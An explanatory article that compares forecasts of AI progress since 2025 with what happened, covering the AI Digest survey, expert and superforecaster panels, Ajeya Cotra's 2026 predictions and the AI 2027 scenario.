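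## Have forecasts since 2025 kept up with the pace?

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 far better than they had predicted those for 2022. Their record since then is mixed. An expert panel's forecasts for 2026 looked too low within months, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best evidence on 2025 is the survey of 421 people whose revenue and Cybench forecasts came up earlier. AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers asked respondents to forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025, as well as AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI, and the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models.

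Most respondents came from AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, according to Epoch AI, so they don't represent AI researchers or the public. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Nine in ten expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They probably followed AI news more closely than most people and were more willing to predict large gains.

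| Test | Task for the AI | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning code | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
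| OSWorld | Do simple tasks with ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | Find and exploit security flaws | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |

The largest of these errors was on Cybench, where the forecast was too low by 1.0 in log-odds, about half of Hypermind's first-year error on MATH in 2022.

The ranges were also about the right width. Between 127 and 149 respondents gave a usable 80% credible interval for each benchmark, and 81% of these intervals contained the result. But the intervals were all for the same five results, so this is only weak evidence of good calibration.

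Some of the results are less exact than they look. On RE-Bench, the AI's starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have done better. A July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so its first and last scores come from different versions of the test.

The organisers also told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, because they didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%. If respondents had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, their median forecast would have been about 71%, which would have closed nearly half of the gap.

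### How much did o3 help?

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered afterwards. The announcement had its largest effect on forecasts for FrontierMath, where the overall median of 40% was so accurate only because two errors cancelled out. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score of 24% exceeded it before 2025 began. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

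OpenAI's o3 reduced the error but also led people to expect too much. Part of the problem was that the final result depended on Epoch AI's own runs, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had made a bolder forecast in May 2025, that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% by December. He even considered 75% reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and a model that could solve most of both would score close to that. He now thinks these levels are a poor guide to what AI can solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he reacted too strongly to o3.

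The announcement probably raised forecasts too far on SWE-bench Verified as well. Binksmith and colleagues later excluded o3's 71.7% because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who started from the o3 figure started almost ten points too high.

Overall, answering late was an advantage. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of its staff and the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st of 413 overall and eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. The top 41 therefore included 33 people who answered later, about 12% of that group, compared with 6% of the early group.

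But forecasters could expect fast progress without having seen o3. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, registered her forecasts about a week before o3 was announced. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They predicted about half the combined revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure. They overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

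They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "High". Many doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making such weapons. Epoch AI counts this as a yes, citing GPT-5.2. That verdict involved some judgement, because OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had said in May that they would be unable to settle the question.

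According to Cotra, the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's real-world usefulness. In 2025 she made the opposite errors, overestimating benchmark progress and underestimating real-world usefulness. She expected revenue of about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

The older Metaculus AI Progress Tournament fits the conventional view better. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters showed no overall bias on these because their errors offset each other. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain that.

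Some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions mostly concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists use mainly for simulations. The number of papers published in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. The tournament is therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark gains than that they overestimated AI's wider effects. Revenue measures more directly whether people find AI worth paying for, and the forecasts of 2025 revenue were much too low.

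### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, as well as members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

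The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The forecast was clearly too low, because under the institute's rules the question can't resolve below 33%. The size of the error is less certain because, as a reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, which was more than any single model had solved by then.

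The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon, in the stricter version that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

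The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. This is close to the average pace since 2019, so they had not assumed that the faster recent pace would last. Their longer-term forecast is harder to explain. Their median date for a model that manages eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. Superforecasters expected the same milestone in 2028 and the public in 2037.

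In 2022, the superforecasters expected AI progress later than the experts did, but here they expected it sooner. They have also changed their minds more. On the institute's scale of technological importance, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised the level they expected AI to reach by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

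### Early results for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its users' work, and it cannot be fully scored until the year ends. Cotra published her own 2026 forecasts in January and has since graded some of them, which gives an earlier indication of how accurate forecasts have been.

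One of her forecasts looked too low within two months. She had expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by December, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record-holder. In early March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

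That figure may be impossible to check. METR's task set had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that her colleagues can produce tasks long enough to measure the models of late 2026.

She had also made ten predictions about specific tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening by December and five harder ones about a 20% chance, so she expected about five of the ten to come true. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes where they stood in August:

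| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |
| Playing games | Match a ten-year-old at Pokémon: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Making games | Produce a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Produce an excellent long game: not done |
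| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |

Cotra judges that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She greatly underestimated progress in mathematics but was about right on logistics and video. Her grades are informal, and she relied heavily on two AI models to find the evidence. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

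Her most accurate forecast so far extended an existing trend. In January, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, set by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026. On that trend, the record in June should have been about 163, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Two forecasting methods have done well since 2025, though they have been tested on very few outcomes. The median forecast of a well-informed crowd was close on most of the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, and extending the recent trend of a broad index has been accurate for half a year. Forecasts based on how hard a test looks have done worse. They were too low on Cybench and too high on FrontierMath. Trends in a single measure are also less dependable than trends in a broad index. For example, METR's long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon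 of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 was already more than halfway there by February.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was bolder than most forecasts. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Lifland, a co-author, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The overall pace can therefore fairly be graded as a prediction, even though such a detailed story was bound to get some things wrong.

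In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with actual events. For each measure, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 18 in reality, the pace is 67%. It estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

The slow rise on SWE-bench Verified lowered the grade, as did OpenAI's valuation, which reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion for OpenAI compared with $18 billion in the story. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 104% as fast as the forecasters' model predicted, but 66% as fast as in a graph they had published with a mistake in it.

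The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors weighted each category of prediction equally, which produced values from 58% to 66%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they consider those predictions less informative.

At 65% of the story's pace, its events would happen about a year late at first, and the delay would grow. Events set at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and happen in late 2027. Those set at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029.

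*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raises the estimate of the pace to 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses about 75%. Part of the increase may come from leaving out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had done so badly. The authors' largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, a mistake the AI Digest respondents also made. The story also has China merging its AI projects and making computing power a national priority in mid-2026, but the authors see no sign of this.

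The forecasters graded their own work and had some discretion over which measures to include. But even the highest figure is below 100%, so they agree that they expected too much.

### Fast scores and later dates

Forecasts of when general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a person can, will arrive have not consistently moved earlier as benchmark scores rose. AI Futures Project reports that its staff moved their dates later during 2025. In February 2026, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness* (2026), a review of an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming general AI arrives before 2100.

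Forecasters can reasonably move a prediction to a later date in a year of record scores if progress was slower than they expected. Someone who thought a milestone was two years away, but learns that progress is running at 65% of the expected pace, should now expect it to take about three years, even if scores rose faster than ever before.

General AI also cannot arrive until the slowest of the necessary abilities does. Under the institute's definition, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Suppose that this requires mathematics, programming and long-term planning, and that a forecaster expects them in 2027, 2028 and 2034. If mathematics arrives a year early, the forecast for general AI stays at 2034, and if planning then looks a year further away, the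 forecast moves to 2035 despite the faster progress in mathematics. Cotra's August results show similar unevenness, with mathematics far ahead of schedule and no AI close to organising a wedding.

People can also agree about future scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects general AI to take decades. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree largely over how well benchmarks track progress towards it. *AI 2027* used METR's time horizon to predict when programming would be automated. Lifland and his colleagues now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to replace them.

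Some late dates are less credible than others. The panel's experts expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score in 2030 that a model reached within weeks, so their median of 2050 deserves less weight. But good short-term forecasts don't validate early dates either. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.
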